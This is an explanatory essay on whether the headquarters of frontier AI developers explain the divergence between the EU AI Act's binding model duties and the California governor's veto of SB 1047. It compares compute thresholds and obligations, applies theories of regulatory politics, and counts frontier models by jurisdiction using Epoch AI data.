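# Where frontier AI developers are based as an explanation for EU–US regulatory divergence

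## The two outcomes and the proposed explanation

The European Union has binding rules for companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. The United States has no federal statute of that kind, and in September 2024 the governor of California vetoed a state bill that would have set comparable rules. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, many of them in California, and few are European. One explanation for the different outcomes is that the EU could regulate because most of the companies were foreign, while California held back from regulating companies based in the state.

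Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what the two texts required and whom they covered. They differed less than "Europe regulates and America doesn't" suggests.

### How a law picks out a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because capability is hard to measure and the frontier keeps moving, legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training to identify these models in law. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) using a large body of data, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A developer can add up the FLOP in a training run, or estimate the total before the run begins. Models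 trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, so the total is a rough measure of capability.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and California's would have been ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would cross the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and California's in just under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips don't reach that maximum.

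Few companies train models at this scale, so a law with such a threshold affects only a few firms, which any legislator could name. This is partly why the location of those firms could plausibly influence the law.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without further national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk, but a separate chapter sets two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform many tasks.

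The lower tier applies to every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists a duty to give information to companies that build products on the model. According to the table, free open-source models are exempt from this duty and from the technical documentation requirement, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary.

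The upper tier applies to models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act's *Article 55* ties that phrase to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to harms that can spread at scale, including harms to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models have further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
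- to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- to monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- to keep the model adequately secure against cyberattack.

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk tier. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. With that notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays in the tier. The Commission can also designate a model using a separate list of criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider that objects can ask for a reassessment after six months. The threshold can also change, because the Commission can amend the criteria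 as the technology develops, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. The Commission's later decisions are as open to political pressure as the original vote.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. Enforcement was weak for the first year. Only the Commission can enforce the model rules, and Stephenson Harwood's *Obligations on providers of GPAI models under the EU AI Act* (2024) describes a grace period for fines that ran until 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since that date the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers can be fined just for refusing a request for information. A few days before 2 August 2026, the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation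 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change the model duties or their dates.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's bill, SB 1047. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that further trained a covered model would also have come under the bill if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computation thresholds every year, but the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation.

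The bill focused on "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity to public safety. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argue that this duty was less new than the fight over the bill implied, because American tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products don't hurt people.

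The procedure around that duty was new and began before training. A developer would first have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add safeguards, and it could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from an online archive of AI legislation, also requires annual outside audits from 2026, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and reporting of safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

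For violations that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million floor, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The EU's 3% of turnover can be much larger. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, it is €300 million.

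Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill classified models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Exactly a year later, he signed a lighter law, SB 53. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, it requires large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Congress had still passed no statute on frontier models by December 2026.

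The EU's rules clearly covered more than SB 1047, with a threshold ten times lower and a much wider idea of harm, but SB 1047 was stricter in places. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, concludes that the bill's shutdown requirement went well beyond anything EU negotiators considered, and that the AI Act, unlike SB 1047, does not require outside evaluation. These stricter provisions bear on the proposed explanation, because a governor with no AI companies in the state might also have balked at them.

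### Legal reach does not depend on headquarters

Neither the EU's law nor California's proposed law limits its coverage to companies from a particular place.

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains "placing on the market" as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This generally includes building the model into the provider's own product and offering that product in the EU. Developers in Paris and San Francisco therefore have the same duties on the same facts, except that a provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Act largely doesn't cover what a company does with a model before placing it on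 the market.

SB 1047 contained no clause as explicit as the EU's. Its operative sections defined a developer as any person who trains a covered model, without mentioning where that person is based. Wiener (2024) explained the intended reading in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, an August letter to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill. He wrote that the duties came from "doing business in California" and that a company could escape them only by doing no business there at all. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI suggested companies might leave the state, Wiener called this a "tired argument" for the same reason. Wiener was a sponsor defending his bill, and courts might have had to decide how far the state could reach a company that trained its models elsewhere, but nothing in the bill's text contradicts his reading.

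So a developer could have escaped its duties under either text only by leaving the market, not by moving its head office. If location matters, it matters politically, by affecting whose jobs and tax revenue legislators worry about, which companies they listen to, and who is blamed if an industry leaves.

### The gap in 2024 and the gap in 2026

In 2024 the EU enacted the AI Act and California's governor vetoed a bill, but the two sides did not yet differ in what companies had to do. On the day of the veto, the AI Act's model duties were ten months from applying and twenty-two months from enforcement by fines. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That autumn the same was very nearly true of European policymakers, except that their restrictions had a start date.

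By December 2026 the EU's duties were enforceable, so the contrast in obligations had become real. The contrast in decisions had shrunk, because California had adopted SB 53 and some other states had passed laws of their own. CSIS finds that the American and international texts it compared share a core requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework, often with redactions, and assess and mitigate the risks of their models. It also finds that no state law yet covers as many models or kinds of risk as the EU's rules do, or defines harm as broadly. Besides this gap in breadth, the US still has no federal statute. The location of headquarters is a poor explanation for the narrowing, unless many companies moved in those two years, but it may still help to explain why California's rules are lighter.

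The comparison also mixes levels of government. The EU's natural counterpart is Congress, which has not passed a bill, while the California veto was one official's decision about a bill that both houses of the state legislature had approved. Congress's inaction and the veto could have different causes. The veto is the better test case because the governor gave written reasons for it and because the developers cluster in California.

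### The hypothesis in two forms

A home developer is one headquartered in the jurisdiction that is making the rules. The home-jurisdiction hypothesis is that a jurisdiction regulates frontier developers less the more of them it hosts. The veto message gives this some surface support, since its third paragraph begins with the statement that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This shows that the governor had location in mind, but not that location determined the veto.

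The strong form claims that having few home developers was necessary for the EU's rules and that having many caused the veto of SB 1047. It implies that if Europe had hosted California's developers, the AI Act would have contained no binding duties for frontier models, and that if California had hosted only Europe's, Newsom would have signed the bill. Either claim could be false without the other being false, so evidence that the EU would have legislated anyway does not weaken the claim about the veto, and vice versa.

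The weak form is that hosting developers, along with other causes, lowers the odds of binding rules or softens their content. This claim describes a tendency, so no single law refutes it. California's SB 53 is consistent with it, since a place with many home developers can still regulate them lightly. But the weak form could be too easy to satisfy, because almost any concession to industry can be attributed to a home company's influence. It explains something only if concessions vary with where developers are based, and not just with the amount of lobbying, since foreign companies can pay for most lobbying as well as domestic ones can.

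## Why hosting developers might weaken regulation, and what that predicts

A law's reach doesn't depend on where a developer is headquartered, so location can weaken regulation only through politics. Economists and political scientists described several ways this could happen, mostly decades before frontier models existed, but their arguments don't all imply the same effect.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

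Olson (1965), an American economist, asked when people who share an interest will pay to pursue it. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the reasoning. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who paid nothing towards it. If an industry consists of two identical firms, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins, which may be enough to make lobbying worthwhile. With ten firms each gets a tenth, and with a million beneficiaries each gets a millionth, which is too little to justify lobbying. Large groups organise only if they can reward or punish members individually, as a union does when it makes membership a condition of employment. Olson's examples of groups that mostly stay unorganised are consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed.

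Rules for frontier models fit this pattern well because a handful of developers would pay for compliance, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of serious harm, is spread thinly across everyone.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), another American economist, George Stigler, treated regulation as something that industries get from political parties in exchange for "votes and resources", with resources including campaign money and help with fundraising. If a policy costs each outsider very little, outsiders have no reason to find out about it and fight it. Stigler mostly used this theory to explain rules that industries want, but thought it also covered rules they don't want.

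The argument so far doesn't depend on where companies are based, since foreign firms can be as few and as rich as domestic ones. Location matters because of votes. A foreign company can hire lobbyists, but most of its employees and suppliers vote elsewhere. Stigler uses the size of an occupation to measure its political power, and remarks that one would sometimes want to exclude non-citizens from the count. For frontier AI, though, votes alone are a weak argument, because very few of California's about 39 million residents work for a frontier developer.

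Stigler also tested whether local interests shape local rules. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Railways wanted tight limits on a competitor, and farmers who owned trucks wanted loose ones. Across 48 states, the limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks competed with them less) and where more of the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. This is a close precedent for the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, because it compares many jurisdictions regulating the same technology. But far fewer than 48 jurisdictions have seriously considered rules for frontier models. A second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave much weaker results, which Stigler conceded weren't robust.

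### Dependence on business, and the threat to leave

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a different argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out at length. Voters hold governments responsible for jobs, prices and growth, but private companies make most of the decisions that determine them. A government can forbid a company to do something but can't order it to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Lindblom wrote that an official who understands this "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to defer to business. A 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books adds that companies can warn of poor performance if they don't get what they want, and that governments must generally accommodate them, although companies don't always win.

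The hypothesis needs a government that relies on AI companies for investment and tax revenue, even if few voters work at them. Governments rely mostly on companies that operate in their territory. Lindblom's version is harder to test than Stigler's because a governor might spare an industry in anticipation of what it might do, and there may then be no meeting or letter to find. A lack of recorded pressure is therefore weak evidence against Lindblom's version.

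Blokland's own example is the Tesla car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with about 1.1 million people in work. The factory was to open with 12,000 employees. Other German states had wanted it, and in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern politicians blamed each other for losing it. Ministers openly courted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Dependence gave the company access and goodwill, but no exemption from German permit law. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but at the beginning of 2022 it still couldn't, because it lacked a final building permit.

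The example also shows that the location of a company's headquarters is an imperfect measure of which governments depend on it. Tesla is an American company, but it had this much influence in Brandenburg because of a factory. An American AI developer with a research office or a data centre in Europe also gives a European government a stake in its success.

An exit threat is a company's warning that it will move, or withhold products, if a rule is adopted. California, as a host, was exposed to both kinds of threat, while the EU was exposed mainly to the loss of products. Stigler explains why moving can be such an effective threat. If junior executives in one state organised to raise their salaries, employers would recruit elsewhere, and for the same reason it is hard to regulate only one part of an integrated market. But the threat works in that example because employers avoid paying the higher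 salaries by leaving. A developer that left San Francisco for Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have been covered by SB 1047, so a threat to move was mostly a protest, or a hedge against later state action. A politician may still take it seriously, because the state would lose the jobs even if the law continued to apply.

### Regulating companies based elsewhere

When the developers are foreign, much of the cost of compliance falls on shareholders and employees who can't vote in the jurisdiction, while its residents get the protection. This makes strict rules politically easier to adopt, but it doesn't make them effective, because a foreign company can always stop selling there.

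Whether a company will stop selling in a market because of its rules depends largely on the size of the market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied her work to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They write that when the EU adopts a strict rule, a multinational company must decide whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for Europe. If it sells the compliant product everywhere, the EU's rule spreads in practice (a "de facto" effect). If other governments copy the rule, it spreads in law (a "de jure" effect).

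Building on Bradford, Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- The EU market is large and multinational companies serve it.
- The EU's rule is stricter than other jurisdictions' rules in at least some respects.
- EU institutions have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations.
- Customers and suppliers don't respond to the rule by going elsewhere.
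- Making two versions of the product costs more than selling the compliant one worldwide.

The EU can bind foreign developers within its own territory as long as they decide to stay in its market. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, which is its share of world GDP. Two other rough methods gave them about 20%, based on AI spending figures that include some non-EU countries, and 22%, based on the EU's share of the software market. A company that left would therefore give up roughly a sixth to a fifth of its potential sales. That is a lot to lose to avoid writing documentation and running tests, though it might not be if the rules required the company to redesign its models.

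The Brussels effect explains how the EU could bind companies it doesn't host, since they would rather comply than leave its market. California's market is also large enough to be worth staying in, and SB 1047's sponsor relied on the same logic. Market size therefore doesn't explain why the EU wanted to bind these companies and California didn't, so the home-jurisdiction hypothesis has to be about motive.

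Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast comes close to assuming the hypothesis. They expected voluntary copying of EU rules mainly in jurisdictions smaller than the US and China, where compatibility with those rules matters and "there are no large domestic AI companies to oppose the measures". They also judged that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had more influence in American politics than in the EU's. As an indicator, they cited the companies' 2020 lobbying budgets, about €22.5 million in the EU and about €56 million in the US. This is weak evidence of influence, because a company may spend more at home only because more of its business is at stake there. The EU budget is also large enough to give the industry a voice in Brussels.

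Hosting can also matter inside the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, Ireland's regulator handles many of the cases against large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by a civil liberties group which found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The backlog may reflect leniency towards the companies Ireland hosts, but critics also blamed a shortage of money, and hosting Amazon's European headquarters did not stop Luxembourg from fining the company €746 million the same year. Member states cannot protect frontier developers through lenient enforcement of the AI Act's model rules, because only the Commission can enforce them. A member state that wants to protect a developer from those rules has to do it while the law is being written or amended.

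### Reasons to expect the opposite

Home developers might want regulation. Stigler's central thesis was that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it, above all by keeping out new rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) likewise describes firms supporting rules that "will kneecap their competitors". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that readers now identify the article with "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it.

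Some features of frontier AI make it plausible that hosting developers weakens regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because training is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. They warn that leading developers may lobby strategically to deter entrants, and mention that OpenAI itself had called for more regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, likewise expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and cites this as a reason not to write new laws for each technology. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) resists that conclusion, arguing that regulation is only sometimes worse than the problem it addresses.

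If hosting developers mainly led to rules that protect established companies from competition, host jurisdictions would have more rules than other places, and those companies could easily afford to comply. SB 1047 would have been a poor barrier to entry because its training-cost threshold would have exempted most newcomers, and its duties would have fallen on the leading developers and their closest challengers. A licence required of every developer would protect established companies better.

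A related possibility fits frontier AI better. A company that already has to follow strict rules abroad may want its home government to adopt them too, so that purely domestic competitors bear the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung describe this effect, and say that some large technology companies began arguing for a US federal privacy law after the GDPR passed. But they knew of only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which anyone had demonstrated the effect.

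Hosts may also understand the technology better. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung point out is close to technically impossible. Later drafts softened the requirement. A government with developers nearby might avoid such mistakes and write rules that cost less for the same protection, which would make them easier to pass. But Dickinson cites the argument that regulators who lack expertise turn to the regulated industry for it. Proximity could leave officials better informed or more dependent on the companies' account of what is feasible, and it's not obvious which effect is larger.

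Finally, a government may regulate leniently in the hope of gaining developers it doesn't have yet. German states competed for Tesla when it had no factory in any of them. A jurisdiction with one small developer may also protect it more than its size would suggest. Stigler found that political decisions favour small firms relative to their output. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. So the EU's developers didn't necessarily have little influence just because there were few of them. Hopes for a future industry also complicate the hypothesis, because they could produce lenient rules in a place that hosts almost no developers.

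### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the argument works. Suppose a rule brings a legislator 30 units of public benefit and costs developers 100 units, and the legislator counts only the part of the cost that developers bear at home. If h is the home share, the rule is worth this much to the legislator:

$$30 - 100h$$

At a home share of 5%, the result is +25 and the legislator supports the rule. At 80%, it is −50 and the legislator opposes it. The break-even share is 30%. The rule is the same in both places, and the legislators care equally about safety.

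This rule costs developers more than three times what the public gains, so a legislator who counted everyone's costs would reject it everywhere. If the benefit were 120, the legislator would support it even with every developer at home. In this simple version, location changes the outcome only for rules whose costs exceed their benefits. Someone who accepts the hypothesis in this form could as easily conclude that Europe regulates too much as that California regulates too little.

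Olson and Stigler's work suggests that a legislator may give developers' costs extra weight, because developers are organised and the public isn't. Suppose the legislator counts each unit of home cost twice. The break-even share for the original rule then drops to 15%. The rule with a benefit of 120 is worth having overall, but it now fails wherever the home share exceeds 60%.

Regulating foreigners may also have a price, for instance if their government responds with tariffs. At a home share of 5%, any fixed retaliation cost above 25 flips the sign. It seems more realistic for retaliation to grow with the burden on foreign companies. If each unit of cost to them brings r units of retaliation, and home costs count once again, the value of the original rule becomes:

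$$30 - 100h - 100r(1 - h)$$

| Retaliation per unit of foreign cost (r) | Net at 5% home share | Net at 80% home share | Break-even home share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | −50 | 30% |
| 0.1 | +15.5 | −52 | 22% |
| 0.2 | +6 | −54 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | −3.5 | −56 | 0% |

At a home share of 5%, the legislator's net benefit from regulating turns negative when r reaches about 0.26. When r is 0.3, even a jurisdiction with no developers would only break even. As r approaches 1, the home share stops mattering, because costs abroad count as much to the legislator as costs at home. A government under enough foreign pressure should therefore behave as if it hosted the companies itself.

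The same arithmetic applies if foreign developers recover a fraction r of their costs by charging local customers more, because the jurisdiction then bears that part too. At a home share of 5%, the legislator would turn against the rule if foreign developers passed on just over a quarter of their costs.

### Five predictions

Companies that a government only hopes to attract can't count as home developers. If they did, they could explain any leniency, and the hypothesis would be untestable. "Weaker" rules have fewer binding duties, narrower coverage, smaller penalties or later deadlines. The predictions follow from the weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form requires effects large enough to determine whether binding rules exist at all.

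1. Across jurisdictions, more home developers go with weaker rules. Finding no such pattern, or the reverse, among jurisdictions with large markets would refute this. Small markets are a poor test, because a small country without developers may hold back simply for fear of losing products. Even a clear pattern would be modest support, since there are few cases and they also differ in institutions, timing and public opinion.

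2. As a home developer grows, rules soften. This compares a jurisdiction with its own past, so lasting differences between places drop out. Rules that stayed the same or tightened while a home developer gained in value and prominence would refute it. If rules softened before the developer mattered, or just after a foreign government made threats, the developer's growth would be a poor explanation.

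3. Within one law, duties on foreign firms outlast duties on home firms. Lawmakers may not mention nationality in the text, so the evidence would be in thresholds and exemptions that happen to spare the home firms. The prediction fails if the duties that negotiators drop would have fallen mainly on foreign companies, or if the ones they keep bind home companies just as tightly.

4. Home firms' lobbying moves lawmakers more than foreign firms' lobbying. It would be refuted if foreign firms won comparable concessions with comparable effort and no home firm on their side. The informative cases are those where the two groups want different things, or where foreign firms get nowhere until a home firm joins them. When everyone asks for the same concession it's hard to say who won it. Olson adds a complication here, because the member of a group with the most to gain may pay for the campaign while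 the others benefit for free. Foreign developers could profit from a home firm's influence without having much of their own.

5. Inside the EU, member states with developers resist most. If governments without developers led the resistance, or if host governments backed strict duties throughout, this would be wrong. It is probably the cleanest of the five comparisons, because member states negotiate over the same text at the same time and under the same procedure. A host government might still resist because it dislikes regulation in general, so a position that changed when a developer appeared would be better evidence than one that had never moved.

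## How many frontier developers each jurisdiction hosts

The home-jurisdiction hypothesis assumes that California hosts most frontier developers and the EU hosts few. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models up to mid-2025 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers headquartered in California at the time of release made 26 of the 33 (79%), and those headquartered in Europe made two (6%).

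| Developer | Headquarters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | California | 8 |
| Google | California | 6 |
| Anthropic | California | 5 |
| Meta | California | 2 |
| xAI | California | 2 |
| Inflection | California | 2 |
| Nvidia | California | 1 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

The imbalance is smaller if one counts companies instead of models. Seven of the twelve developers are Californian and one is European. Counting companies probably suits Olson's argument about lobbying better, because a company with eight models doesn't lobby eight times as much as a company with one.

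All the American models on the list come from California, so the state and the country have the same total. By this measure, California's legislators all have frontier developers in their state, but members of Congress from the other 49 states have none in theirs. If Congress has held back because the United States hosts the developers, those members must care about companies based elsewhere in the country.

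### How good the estimates are

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing even the size of several of their largest models. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate the amount, and some of its methods are much better than others.

The best method for estimating training compute uses the number of weights in the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), by a common rule of thumb. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. For GPT-4, Epoch AI instead used OpenAI's hardware and the length of the training run.

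When a developer doesn't disclose enough to calculate a model's training computation, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. It takes models whose training computation is known, fits a curve relating computation to the score on each test, and uses each curve to estimate the new model's computation. The final estimate is the median across tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

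Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their developers have enough hardware. All eight are from OpenAI or Google, so probably few of them are below the threshold.

Europe's total is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute from its known training cost and a cloud provider's prices, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only 10% above the threshold. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2, which is based partly on test scores, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An overestimate of average size for that method would mean the model is actually below the threshold. The EU's true total could therefore be zero. It could also be more than two, because Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out.

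California still leads without these borderline cases. Excluding the nine models with estimates under 2 × 10^25 raises the state's share to 21 of the remaining 24.

### Newer and broader counts

The list is now well out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Some of these will be European, especially given Mistral's growth since 2024.

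More recent data show the same pattern. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training computation in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

The AI Index counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, being highly cited or widely used, or having historical importance. There is no minimum amount of computation, so this group is broader than frontier models. In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5. France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong produced one each. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia produced 48 between them, so most of the American total again comes from California.

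The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model can count for more than one country. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) also uses the authors' institutions. This rule should favour Europe, because one researcher in Paris is enough for a model to count for France, but France was credited with only one.

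California received about $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025, or 76%, so investment is about as concentrated there as model development. Jobs are more spread out. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the state had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, ahead of Texas with 8.8%. California seems to dominate in models and capital, but its share of jobs looks much more ordinary, and Stigler's argument about votes depends on jobs.

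### Where "32 of the world's 50" comes from

Newsom's veto message said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but cited no source. The figure almost certainly comes from Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024), which was published five months before the veto and lists 32 of its 50 companies as headquartered in California. Of the rest, seven are elsewhere in the United States, six in the EU, two in Britain, two in Canada and one in Australia.

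The figures for the year before also match. In August 2023, Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023) reported that 35 companies on the Forbes list were Californian. A month later, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023) said the state had 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

Forbes was not trying to identify frontier developers, or even the largest AI companies. The list covers only privately held companies, which excludes Google, Meta and Nvidia. Companies apply to be on it, and about 1,900 did in 2024. An algorithm and panels of judges then assess the applicants' business promise and technical use of AI. Sequoia, one of the two investment firms that produce the list with Forbes, describes the algorithm as proprietary on its page *AI 50*, and had invested in 11 of the 50 companies.

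Only two of the 32 Californian companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, appear on Epoch AI's list. The others include an image-generation company, a maker of humanoid robots and a defence contractor, and most would have had no duties as developers under SB 1047. The figure of 32 is reasonable evidence that California dominates AI startups, but it is a poor measure of how many companies the bill would have regulated.

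Descriptions of the Forbes list of 50 AI companies changed as people repeated them. Fortune called the 50 the world's "largest" AI companies. In a video transcribed by Gigafact, Newsom called them the "50 top market cap AI companies". Market capitalisation is the stock-market value of a publicly traded company, and no company on the Forbes list was publicly traded.

### What counts as home

Headquarters are easy to count, but they are an imperfect guide to a government's stake in a company, as Tesla's factory in Brandenburg shows. They can also move. Epoch AI now lists xAI as SpaceXAI, and SpaceX is based in Texas. If xAI's two models were counted there, California would have 24 of the 33 models.

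The location of research staff is a more serious complication, mainly because Google DeepMind has its main office in London. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted DeepMind's models as British until April 2023, when it merged with Google's Californian AI team, and as multinational after that. If all six Google models on Epoch AI's list were counted as British, California's share would fall from 79% to 61%. That surely overstates Britain's share, but it shows how much the count depends on one company. The EU's total would not change, because Britain had left the EU before any of these models existed.

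A developer's investors may be based in a different jurisdiction from the developer itself. Most of the $11.3 billion that OpenAI had raised by April 2024 came from Microsoft, which is based in Washington state. Mistral has taken money from Californian venture capital firms, so part of the profit from lenient European rules would go to investors there. A French minister might still care more about where Mistral's engineers live than about who owns its shares.

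Data centres give states well beyond California a stake in the AI industry. The largest one that Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and cost about $35 billion. Under Lindblom's argument about investment, Indiana is arguably more of a host to Anthropic than the location of the company's headquarters suggests. The AI Index counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Data centres may help explain why members of Congress from states without a developer would worry about the industry.

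The broadest definition includes companies that build products on other companies' models. Site Selection, a magazine about where businesses locate, reports that the data firm PitchBook tracks 34,900 AI companies, and that 70 of the 500 most highly capitalised are in San Francisco. Europe is better represented among these companies than among frontier developers, with six of the 50 companies on the Forbes list, including the translation service DeepL. But their interests may differ from those of frontier developers. A European software company could benefit from the information that the AI Act makes model providers share with it. Counting such companies as "home developers" would mix firms that the rules burden with firms that may gain from them, so headquarters remain the better measure for the hypothesis, despite their faults.

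### The count at the time of each decision

Because a model released in 2025 can't explain a vote in 2023, the following table sorts the models on Epoch AI's list by when their developers announced or released them. The September 2024 figures are ranges because OpenAI had by then shown its video model Sora and a preview of its reasoning model o1 but had not fully released either, and because ByteDance's Doubao-pro is hard to date.

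| Date | All models | California | China | EU | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, political agreement on the AI Act | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024, veto of SB 1047 | 17–20 | 12–14 | 2–3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mid-2025, end of the list | 33 | 26 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

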